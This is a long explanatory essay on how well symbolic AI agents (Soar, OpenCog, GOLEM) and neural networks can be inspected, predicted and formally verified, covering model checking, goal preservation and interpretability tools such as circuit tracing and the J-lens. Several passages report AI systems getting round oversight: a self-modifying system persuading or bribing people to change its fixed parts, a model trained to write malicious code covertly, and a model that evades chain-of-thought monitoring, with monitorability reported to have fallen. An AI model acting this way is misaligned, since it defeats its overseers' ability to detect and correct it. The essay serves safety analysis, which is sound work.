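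In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues gave people small sets of if-then rules in two invented settings, one about meals and one about medicine, so that nobody could answer from ordinary knowledge. Participants had to work out what the rules would recommend, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or say whether the answer would change if one input changed. The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often conditions were repeated, and the number of new concepts that the rules defined and then used.

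More complicated rules generally took people longer, and new concepts slowed them down the most. This matters for Soar because its elaboration rules exist to define new concepts. Laird's example is a rule that marks an object as close enough to pick up if it is no more than 8 inches away. Other rules can then test the mark without repeating the distance. This saves the programmer work, but a person predicting the robot's behaviour has to remember the definition or look it up.

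Neither experiment shows how well experts would do with a large program. The participants were ordinary people recruited online, and a trained reviewer with good tools and several weeks should do better. But the reviewer's task is also far harder. If people struggle with a formula that has eight inputs, training alone probably wouldn't let them foresee the combined effect of 5,000 rules.

### Knowledge spread across many Atoms

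Soar systems become harder to predict from their parts as they grow, which is an unwanted result of size. Goertzel, OpenCog's main designer, is counting on something similar to make OpenCog intelligent. He thinks of a mind as the set of patterns associated with an intelligent system, and he expects cognitive synergy between the components to let the whole do things that none of the parts could do separately.

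*Glocal Memory* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2010) proposes that a system should store the same knowledge both locally and globally. The local part of "cat" is a single Node with that name. The global part is a pattern of activity in which many Atoms tend to become important together when the system deals with cats. In OpenCog Classic, the attention system would have produced such patterns by passing importance from one Atom to another.

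Suppose a household robot has Nodes for "cup", "steam", "child" and "table edge", among thousands of others. After months in a family's kitchen, these four usually become important together, and when they do, the robot's planning software tends to choose actions that move cups away from the edge. The robot now behaves as if it had a rule about keeping hot drinks away from children, but no Atom contains that rule. A reviewer who printed the AtomSpace would find four readable Nodes and some numbers that had been changing constantly.

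A reviewer can't read a pattern like this as they would a rule, because it isn't stored as an item. They could still find it by logging which Atoms were important at each moment and looking for groups that recur. Trying every possible group is impractical, since even 1,000 Atoms contain more than 10^41 different groups of 20. After finding a group, the reviewer would have to lower the importance of its members and see whether the robot started leaving cups at the edge. These are experiments on a running system, much like those researchers run on neural networks.

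OpenCog's designers planned a partial remedy called map formation, which would look for Atoms that were often active together and create a new Atom to represent the group. A reviewer could then have found and inspected the new Atom. But it might have captured only part of the pattern, and the software wouldn't have given it an English name that a person could understand. Deleting it wouldn't necessarily have changed the robot's behaviour, because the original Atoms would still have become important together.

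It is unclear how much of this applies to a real system. Nobody maintains the old attention code, and a small Hyperon program with a dozen rules has no hidden patterns of this kind. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel recalls spending much of the early 1990s trying to build self-organising pattern-recognition systems, which led to no practical applications. He wondered whether they were too small or the approach had a deeper flaw. If the problem was size, the patterns should appear just as the AtomSpace becomes too large for anyone to read.

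Engineers in other fields use a theory of how parts combine to predict how complicated machines will behave. An aircraft designer can predict that a wing will lift without following every molecule of air. Goertzel uses the same comparison and concedes that no theory of general intelligence can yet guide design as precisely as fluid dynamics guides aircraft design. Without such a theory, a reviewer who has read every Atom in a large OpenCog system would still have to run it to find out what it does.

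## What can be proved about a symbolic agent

A reviewer can't foresee what thousands of rules will do together. A proof could make up for this because it can cover every situation, including those nobody thought of. The safety argument assumes that people can prove safety properties of a symbolic agent and that these properties stay true as the agent changes.

### Checking every state of a small robot

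In model checking, a person writes a finite model of a system and a property that should always hold. Software starts from the model's initial state, follows every possible step, and tests the property in each state it reaches. If a state breaks the property, the software prints the steps that led there as a counterexample.

A Soar-like robot might have two operators, "forward" and "wait". One rule proposes both, another makes "forward" better than "wait", and a third prohibits "forward" when the sensor reading is "blocked". The property to check is that the robot never selects "forward" while an obstacle is present.

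The model needs two facts, whether there is an obstacle and what the reading is, because the reading determines the operator. That makes four possible states:

| Obstacle | Reading | Operator | Reachable if the reading is current? | Reachable if it is one cycle old? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Clear | Forward | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Blocked | Wait | Yes | Yes |
| No | Blocked | Wait | No | Yes |
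| Yes | Clear | Forward | No | Yes, and it breaks the property |

With a perfect, up-to-date sensor, the robot reaches only two states and the property holds in both. If the reading is one decision cycle old and obstacles can appear at any time, the model checker finds this counterexample:

1. The path is empty and the reading is "clear", so the robot selects "forward".
2. A person steps in front of it. The reading is still "clear", because the sensor took it a cycle ago, and the robot selects "forward" again.

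As with the tank in TankSoar, adding another rule that reads the same sensor won't help. The builders could install a faster sensor, or make the robot slow enough to stop in time and prove that it never hits anyone. They could also settle for a weaker property, that the robot never selects forward while the reading is blocked, which holds in all four states.

Every extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states. Twenty facts allow 1,048,576 states, which a model checker working through a million states per second would cover in about a second. Forty facts allow about 1.1 trillion states, which would take nearly 13 days, and 60 facts would take more than 36,000 years. Real checks are often faster, because many combinations can never occur and because symbolic model checkers use formulas to represent large sets of states without listing each one.

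### A Soar copilot in a model checker

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) applied this method to a Soar agent in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*. Their agent is a copilot for short passenger flights in cities, and they tested it in a flight simulator. It warns the pilot if one of three position sensors disagrees with the others, and it presents other landing sites if the pilot aborts a landing. The pilot makes the final decision.

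They began with the team as a whole. They wrote down what the copilot and the pilot should each do, and proved that the team then has nine desired properties. One is that the active sensor doesn't change if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. The proof assumes that the pilot answers every warning, and they left late or missing answers to future work.

It also assumes that the copilot meets its requirements. To check this assumption, they wrote a program that translates Soar rules into the language of nuXmv, a symbolic model checker. For instance, one Soar rule proposes the operator "takeoff" if the aircraft is in vertical flight mode and the throttle is below 0.9. In the translation, the same conditions set a variable for the current operator to "takeoff".

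They ran 24 queries for the unreliable sensor and 26 for the aborted landing. Some tested whether the agent could reach a certain altitude, others whether the throttle always stayed at or below 1.0, and others whether the agent reacted to a sensor error. The longest query covered 140 steps of execution. nuXmv verified, for example, that the translated copilot doesn't change sensors until the current one is faulty and the pilot agrees.

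Modelling, simulation and checking together exposed nine errors, five of them in the agent's design. In one, the conditions covered throttle values below and above 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, and the throttle rose past its maximum of 1.0. The mistake was a missing equals sign, which a reviewer could easily overlook. In another, the copilot recommended switching to a different sensor without checking that it was reliable.

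Two of the other errors were in the translation. Soar's variables have no declared types, so the translator has to infer them, and it got some wrong. A wrong declaration for the air brake made nuXmv prove every property that should have failed. The team noticed the type errors because nuXmv proved properties immediately. A positive result from a model checker is therefore only as reliable as the translation, and it is wise to include some properties that should fail.

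The translation also simplifies Soar. It gives each operator either priority or no priority, whereas Soar has a system of preferences. It puts operators with priority at the top of a list, and nuXmv takes the first one whose conditions hold. Two operators that would tie in Soar never tie in the model, so nuXmv wouldn't explore what the agent does after a tie. The published algorithm has no step for substates or long-term memories, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues left learning to future work. These gaps probably matter little for a copilot that follows a set sequence of operations, but they would matter a great deal for an agent whose safety depends on a "prohibit" preference or on reasoning in a substate.

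In a separate project on translating agents' decision procedures, Bhattacharyya acknowledges that "fundamental differences" remain between cognitive and formal representations. Gall and Frühwirth (2017) work on this problem directly for ACT-R, the other long-established architecture. In *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*, they argue that ad hoc implementations get in the way of formal reasoning, and they define mathematically what the core of ACT-R does at each step. With such a definition, someone can prove that a translation preserves an agent's behaviour instead of finding translation errors one by one.

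### Checking what an agent believes

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues avoid translation by checking the program that will run. They study belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which have beliefs (which may be wrong), desires (long-term goals) and intentions (the goals they are currently pursuing). The programmer writes plans that apply when the agent has certain beliefs and goals, much as Soar's rules apply when their conditions match.

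Their model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent's program inside a special version of the software that executes Java. It follows one possible path to its end, then goes back to the last point where something else could have happened and follows that path instead. It keeps track of the states it has visited so that it doesn't explore them twice.

Dennis and colleagues also change what they try to prove. The usual safety property is that nothing bad ever happens:

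□ ¬bad

Here □ means "at all future moments" and ¬ means "not". They replace it with a property about beliefs, written B:

□ B ¬bad

The property to prove is that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. For the small robot, this is like settling for a proof that it never selects forward while the reading is blocked. In a search-and-rescue example, the property is that if a robot believes it has found a trapped person, it eventually either believes the person is free or intends to free them.

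Dennis and colleagues argue that it is most crucial to establish that an agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. This is a reasonable standard for judging a pilot's decisions, and explicit beliefs make it possible to state and check. But the robot that drives into a person because its reading is out of date also meets this standard. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its effects on the world.

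The approach makes fewer assumptions about the outside world because AJPF can try every combination of inputs. This takes a lot of computation, since even ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 combinations at each step. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) calls AJPF's need to execute all possible paths a significant bottleneck, and *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) calls the tool "particularly slow". The 2024 paper also reports a time of 1.3 seconds for a model with 98 states, but that time is for PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities, and it is a poor guide to how long AJPF would take on a realistic agent.

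Researchers still use AJPF because a slow check before deployment doesn't slow the agent down afterwards. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) applies it to a driving agent, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents partly because AJPF can check them.

### Properties, environments and learning

Someone has to state a property precisely before software can check it, which is easy for "the throttle never exceeds 1.0" but hard for "the robot never does anything harmful." Even modest requirements can be impossible to check as written. The copilot's requirements mention a sensor that the copilot recommends, but the Soar agent had no concept of a recommended sensor, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues had to check the nearest equivalent.

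They also had to model the aircraft. Without a description of how throttle affects altitude, nuXmv produced a counterexample in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle. In another counterexample, faulty sensors returned to normal before the agent had diagnosed the fault. The first is physically impossible, but the second seems possible in a city where tall buildings interfere with GPS. Engineers waste time on impossible accidents if their model of the environment is too loose, and miss real ones if it is too strict. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes the same difficulty for ordinary software that interacts with its surroundings, where either the user supplies the assumptions about the environment or a tool infers them.

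Learning causes a different problem, because a proof about yesterday's rules doesn't cover a rule the agent learned today. The small robot might learn a chunk that sends the motor command directly, without selecting "forward". Its builders have several ways to deal with this:

- They can turn learning off after the check, and give up what the agent would have learned.
- They can repeat the check after every new rule. If a check takes an hour and the agent learns a rule every ten minutes, they will never catch up unless the agent waits.
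- They can rely on properties of the fixed architecture. Soar never selects a prohibited operator, whatever rules the agent has learned, but this doesn't stop a rule that bypasses operators.
- They can put a small, fixed program between the agent and the motors that blocks any forward command while the reading is "blocked", and prove that this program works.

The last option is probably the most practical, but it isn't an advantage of symbolic agents, because the blocking program would work equally well if the commands came from a neural network.

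Bhattacharyya's group has since turned to learning-enabled agents. Soar's publication list includes two 2025 papers on them by Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues. One combines architecture modelling, formal verification and human interaction.

### Why no checker works for every program

Hyperon's language, MeTTa, raises a harder problem than a large number of states. Its rules can call themselves any number of times, and it can express any computation that a computer can perform. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program in such a language, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

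The same reasoning applies to whether a program will ever raise a robot arm's speed limit. Suppose a checker could always answer this correctly. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P in a separate AtomSpace, where P can't touch the limit, and then raises the limit. The new program raises the limit only if P finishes, so the checker's answer would also settle whether P ever finishes.

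Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine for every program P whether P will finish. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run forever if the checker predicted that it would finish, and it would stop if the checker predicted that it would run forever. Both predictions would be wrong, so neither checker can exist.

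The limit applies to MeTTa, to ordinary languages such as Python, and to Soar if its working memory can grow without bound, whether or not the program rewrites itself. A real computer has finite memory, so in theory a model checker could go through all its states, but even one kilobyte of memory has more than 10^2,400 possible states.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that handles every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. If a MeTTa program contains no command for adding or removing Atoms, calls no outside code and can't build such commands as it runs, its speed limit will stay the same. A checker could approve only programs that pass this test. It would reject some harmless programs, but it would never approve one that could change its speed limit.

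Another answer is to restrict the language or the programs people write in it. AJPF, for example, assumes that a run contains a finite number of different states. Restricting MeTTa enough to make checking easy, however, would probably mean giving up self-modification. People can also use theorem proving, in which software checks a logical argument about a program without visiting each state. Jensen's *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* explores this for agent programs.

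### GOLEM and goals that survive rewriting

For a system that rewrites itself, the most important property to prove may be that its goals stay the same. *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (Goertzel, 2008) describes the danger as "goal drift", in which a system gradually changes its own code and unintentionally ends up with different goals.

His proposed solution is GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture, which builders could wrap around OpenCog or another AI system. As Goertzel describes it, GOLEM replaces its own program in these steps:

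1. The Searcher looks for a new program that might do better than the current one.
2. The Predictor estimates how likely each possible future is if GOLEM runs that program.
3. The Goal Evaluator rates how well each of those futures fulfils the goal.
4. The Metaprogram installs the program with the best chance of achieving the goal.

A separate component, the Tester, evaluates candidate Predictors by how well they would have predicted past events. GOLEM can use the same process to improve the Searcher and the Predictor.

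Suppose GOLEM controls the hospital robot, and its goal is to deliver medicine without hurting anyone. It estimates that the current program has a 95% chance of success and a faster one has 97%, so it installs the faster one. But if the robot has worked only in lit corridors, the Predictor may not account for the camera failing in the dark, and the Tester won't expose the mistake because its records contain no dark corridors. GOLEM would then have installed a more dangerous program even though its goal hadn't changed.

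Goertzel wants a system to keep its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent, a property he calls "steadfastness". In the "fixed" version of GOLEM, the Goal Evaluator, the Metaprogram, the Tester and the structure of the historical records never change, while in the "adaptive" version everything can. Goertzel considers the fixed version more suitable for safety proofs, but thinks the adaptive one would learn better and might be ethically preferable.

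The case for steadfastness assumes that the fixed parts stay fixed, that people express the goal as a rating of possible futures, and that the Predictor is accurate enough about programs more capable than any it has seen. In the abstract of *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) offers an "informal but careful argument" that the design "may be capable" of preserving its goals, so steadfastness is a plausible but unproved hypothesis.

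The Gödel machine, an older and stricter proposal, would change its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) notes that nobody had implemented it, and rejects its reliance on computationally intensive searches and formal proofs. GOLEM needs less computation because it accepts estimates, but it can't be certain that a change is an improvement.

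### Goertzel's later approach

Fixed GOLEM is easier to prove safe because parts of it can't be changed. Ten years after the GOLEM paper, Goertzel wrote in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) that this approach won't work for AGI at or above the human level. He argues that the changeable parts will often find ways around the fixed ones, and that the system could persuade or bribe people to change what it can't.

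He proposes metagoals instead, which are goals about how a system should manage its other goals. Some aim to keep the top-level goals stable, and others let them change slowly. The mathematics for stable goals comes from the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be one round of self-modification, x and y two possible conditions of the system, and d the distance between them. F is a contraction if, for some number c below 1 and for every x and y:

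d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y)

Each round then brings any two conditions closer together. If c is 0.5, the distance between them at least halves each time, and after ten rounds it is less than a thousandth of its original size. The theorem guarantees that repeated rounds lead to a single condition that F leaves unchanged. Goertzel applies a version of the theorem to probabilities over the system's possible states.

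The theorem doesn't guarantee that the final condition is a good one. Every starting point leads to the same place, so systems that start with kind goals and systems that start with cruel ones would end up alike. The outcome therefore depends on whether the metagoals produce the right F, and on whether a real system's changes are contractions at all. Goertzel presents his proofs only as rough sketches and doesn't expect anyone to solve the problem fully in a general and realistic way.

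In his 2026 interview with Shapira, Goertzel said he had convinced himself mathematically that a system above a certain level of intelligence can, with high probability, keep beneficial goals as it modifies itself. Such a system could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He had not found a way to prove the same for a system that is "just barely human-level intelligent", because it would be much worse at modelling itself.

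His current experiments are still well below that level. OmegaClaw, an agent partly written in MeTTa, can rewrite its own code during a conversation and occasionally breaks itself, so his team made it test changes on a copy of itself first. This is a sensible precaution against crashes, but a short test can't rule out a change that affects the agent's goals only months later.

Shapira agreed that a sufficiently advanced system would probably keep its goals, but he worried about earlier systems. One of these could write a successor with different goals, and if the successor were superintelligent, people might find out too late to stop it. The first versions might also settle on goals that are "actually horrible for us". If Goertzel is right about the threshold, this objection is stronger, because a system that crossed it with bad goals would be good at keeping them.

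Goertzel replied that the main obstacle is that nobody has formally modeled people and their surroundings well enough to prove what a self-modifying system would do among them. He said that AI systems can already help write formal proofs and that his own designs are precise enough to reason about. He added that even much simpler projects, such as putting all known mathematics into formal logic, get too little money.

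## How inspecting a neural network compares

A symbolic agent with thousands of rules may be hard to predict, and only some of its properties may be provable, but it may still be easier to check than a neural network doing the same job. That depends on how much people can learn about the network, and when Muehlhauser wrote about transparency in 2013, they could learn very little. As of late 2026, researchers can find some structure they understand inside large language models and test whether it affects what the models write. They can't yet do this for most of a model's behaviour.

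### Why nobody reads the weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, and a stack of layers changes this list one layer at a time. Each layer uses its weights to compute the changes, and one part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every token that could come next.

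Anyone who has a language model's file can print every weight, but the weights are hard to read because the neurons they connect often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). This is probably due to superposition, in which the model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has more concepts to represent than it has neurons.

A toy network with two neurons and three concepts shows how this can work:

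| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Rain | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tuesday | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 goes up for dogs and down equally for rain and for Tuesdays, so someone who watches only that neuron can't give it a sensible name. A later layer can still detect rain by computing −0.5 × neuron 1 + 0.87 × neuron 2, which gives about 1 for rain and about −0.5 for either of the others. This works as long as few concepts occur together. If all three are present, the numbers cancel out and the network detects none of them.

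A reviewer can delete the rule about cracked blocks in Soar without altering the others, but changing a weight attached to neuron 1 in the toy network affects how the next layer handles dogs, rain and Tuesdays.

### Features and circuits

Researchers can partly undo superposition. They train a second network to reproduce the model's internal calculations using a much larger set of units, called features, and penalize it for using many at once. Many features match something a person can name, such as Texas.

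A feature starts out without a descriptive name, like the robot arm's R43, and a researcher labels it after looking at the texts that activate it. The label can be wrong or too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, completes with the word "during". A true feature for saying "during" would have been active on all twelve, but they found no feature that was.

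Their method, circuit tracing, works like this:

1. Train features to stand in for the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used up to 30 million.
2. Run one prompt and record which features become active, usually around a hundred per token.
3. Calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered the later ones. The result is an attribution graph, with arrows leading from the prompt to the answer. Whatever the features fail to reproduce goes into the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
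4. Remove the features with little influence. This typically cuts the graph to a tenth of its size and loses about 20% of the explanation.
5. Change some of the remaining features in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completes with "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of evidence as deleting a Soar rule and watching the behaviour change,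 so the Texas features pass the test for faithfulness on this prompt.

Most of the model's behaviour is harder to explain. Ameisen and colleagues entirely replaced the original parts of an 18-layer research model with features, then compared the next token each version predicted. The two versions agreed on 50% of test prompts, from a set that excluded the easiest ones. In a graph that they present as representative, about 20% of the input to the important features came from error nodes, and 61% of the influence on the answer ran from the prompt without passing through an error node.

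Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say that the examples they published are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Soar's explainer can't list a prohibition that no rule created, and the graphs have a similar limit because they show only active features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "can't answer" that familiar names suppress, so it may invent a fact because one of these features was inactive. A researcher has to suspect this and look for the inactive feature, for example by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up person.

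### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for something narrower than every feature. They want to know which words a model is disposed to say, now or later, at each point in its processing. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a tiny change in a middle layer would affect the last layer:

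J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the list of activations at layer ℓ for token t, and h(final, t′) is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand varied prompts, which removes effects specific to any one prompt. To inspect a new list of activations, a researcher multiplies it by J(ℓ) and applies the model's usual last step for choosing a word, which produces a ranked list of words.

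For example, the researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They ran 50 prompts that each had an unstated middle step, and picked the replacements at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement on 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

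About 25 of the J-lens's words are active at a time, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. That small part still matters a lot for this kind of reasoning. In another test, with 90 prompts, the researchers split the model's representation of the middle step into the part the J-lens can express and a much larger remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the J-lens part fixed.

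A word read out from inside a neural network can affect one of the model's behaviours but not another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the readouts for both tasks, so a reviewer who only read them couldn't have told which task depended on it. A fact in an AtomSpace can also go unused, but a reviewer can at least search for the queries that would use it.

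The method can be useful in safety work. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the readouts even on prompts where its output looked normal. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring these words is enough. The basic J-lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token. It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate, and some of its lists can't be interpreted. A model might also carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without any sign of it in the readouts, just as the Spanish continuation did not depend on the word "Spanish".

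Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which suggests the basic method works on other models but can't confirm the percentages.

### The text a model writes before it answers

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. This chain of thought is the most readable record a neural network produces, since it's in ordinary language, but it may leave out what determined the answer.

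The written steps are at least part of how the model reaches its answer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest J-lens words, Sonnet 4.5 got much worse at school maths problems if it had to answer at once, but it coped far better if it could write out the steps. Presumably the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

But a model can also calculate without writing the calculation down. In another of their experiments, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. It wrote only the sentence, but the J-lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers.

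So it matters how much a model writes in its chain of thought, and developers can't assume that this will stay constant. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on 3 September, reports that the model's monitorability (how well people or programs can detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought) is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's system card calls the decrease "substantial".

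OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Across its evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. These are reasons not to read the result as proof of bad intentions. However, the lower rate of violations is somewhat less reassuring to the extent that evaluators rely on the chain of thought to find them. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

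A design change could make the text even less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, in which activations pass through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more computation before it writes a word. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

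Soar prints a rule's name in its trace because it has just fired that rule, so the agent can't act on one rule and report another. A language model writes its chain of thought, so any training that changes how it writes can also change that chain of thought.

### Why did the robot turn left?

Suppose the hospital robot reaches a junction and turns left, and a reviewer wants to know why. If it runs on Soar, the reviewer can use the `preferences` command. At its most detailed setting, Soar lists the preferences for each operator with the rules that created them and the triples those rules matched. In shortened form, with invented names, the answer might be:

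```
O12 (turn-left) +             from propose*turn-left
      (41: I5 ^left open)
O13 (turn-right) +            from propose*turn-right
      (42: I5 ^right open)
O12 (turn-left) > O13         from prefer*shorter-route
      (57: R2 ^shorter left)
```

The robot could have gone either way, and a rule gave preference to the shorter route. This explanation of the selection is complete, because anyone who applies the eight steps to these three preferences will also get "turn left". If the operators had tied as indifferent, the explanation would have been that Soar picked one at random.

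The listing doesn't explain how the camera software decided that the left corridor was open, or how the motor controller made the turn. If the rule about shorter routes is a chunk, its one line may also stand for hundreds of earlier rule firings. The reviewer can recover them only if someone turned on recording beforehand, and Soar's *explain* shows that this setting is off by default.

Suppose a language model controls the robot by reading a description of the junction and answering "left" or "right". Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test with the letters A and B as the options. The model was given a history of choices ending in A and a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to repeat the choice or switch. After a happy outcome, the J-lens listed words such as "repeat" and "continuation". After a sad one, it listed "switch" and "change". Swapping the activation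 directions for the two sets of words reversed the model's choice in both cases.

For the robot, the reviewer might therefore get a list such as "shorter", "route" and "left", and could swap "left" for "right" to see whether the robot turned the other way. The list alone wouldn't show whether the model chose left because that route was shorter.

The arrows in an attribution graph might answer this, but the graph can omit the crucial step when the options are in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on the text after that letter, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on attention, which the original method copies from the model without explaining. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath,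 Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention.

| Account of the left turn | What the reviewer gets | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Soar's preferences | Every preference, its rule and the facts that matched | Nothing about the selection except random picks; all of the perception and steering |
| Attribution graph | Labelled features joined by arrows | In a representative graph, 39% of the influence from prompt to answer; on about three prompts in four, too much for a satisfying account |
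| J-lens | A ranked list of words for each layer and token | At least 90% of the variation in activations, and how the words relate; swaps failed on 30–46% of trials |
| Chain of thought | Sentences giving reasons | An unknown amount, which can change from one model to the next |

None of these percentages measures a share of the behaviour itself. The variation that the J-lens misses includes a lot of grammar and bookkeeping, which may not affect the turn. Still, only the Soar reviewer can be sure of having the complete reason for the selection.

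### Whether neural networks are open to inspection too

Defenders of neural networks can point out that nothing in one is physically hidden. A researcher can read every weight, copy the whole network, alter any part and rerun the same test as often as needed. Neuroscientists don't have this much access to a brain. Tools for inspecting networks are also becoming more widely available. In May 2025 Anthropic released software for tracing circuits in models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Anyone can use the *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI to set features to chosen values and see how the output changes.

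Networks have one advantage over Soar. Soar's rules use labels supplied by the camera software, so reading the rules doesn't show how that software recognises a person. If one network handles both the picture and the decision, reviewers can use the same tools to inspect both. For example, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens on a model processing an image of a face.

This access is valuable, but people can also copy, edit and rerun a Soar agent. Reading one of the agent's rules shows the condition under which it acts, including in situations that have never come up. Changing a feature in a network shows only what it did on the prompts that were tried, so researchers have to repeat the experiment for others. The weights of the leading commercial models are also mostly available only to the companies that own them, but that is a business decision, and a company could also keep a Soar agent's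 rules secret.

The advantage shrinks as a symbolic system grows, because people learn how a very large one behaves mostly by running it.

Experiments on a neural network help least with proving that something never happens. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^50 different ten-token prompts, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Swapping "spider" for "ant" produces a success rate, which isn't such a proof. By contrast, model checkers have proved properties of translated Soar agents in every state those agents could reach, although the proofs depend on the translation and no longer apply once the agent learns.

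| Property | Soar and OpenCog | Large neural networks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Rules and facts are, if their names are well chosen; learned numbers mostly aren't | Weights aren't; some features and J-lens words are, after analysis; chain of thought is |
| Faithful | Soar's rules drive its choice of operator; facts in the AtomSpace may sit unused | Weights are; features and J-lens words are where an intervention confirms it; chain of thought only partly |
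| Predictable | Single Soar decisions often are; the joint behaviour of thousands of rules mostly isn't | Mostly through testing, with some help from internal readouts |
| Verifiable | Some properties are, under stated assumptions; learning or self-rewriting can undo the proof | Feature and J-lens experiments give evidence about tested prompts, not proofs |

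## What hand-built systems can do, and what changes when a language model is added

A small Soar agent is easier to check than a neural network, but the safety argument holds only if an explicit system can also do the same work. Soar and OpenCog have both controlled real robots, though mostly in settings their builders had prepared for. Builders now often connect them to a language model to get beyond those settings, and people can then inspect only part of the combined system.

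### Robots, games and genomics

Several Soar agents have learned tasks from a human teacher. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (1995) describes Instructo-Soar, which controlled a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, buttons, an electromagnet and a light. It started with some simple actions, and a person taught it more complicated ones in ordinary English. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) describes a later agent that has learned tasks ranging from puzzles to patrols. The agent has run on a tabletop arm, two other robots and two simulators.

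These agents and TacAir-Soar's simulated pilots are good evidence that Soar can do useful work once somebody has supplied suitable knowledge, but weaker evidence that it can cope with situations nobody planned for. For example, Mohan and colleagues note that their robot arm learned prepositions from a fixed set of basic spatial tests.

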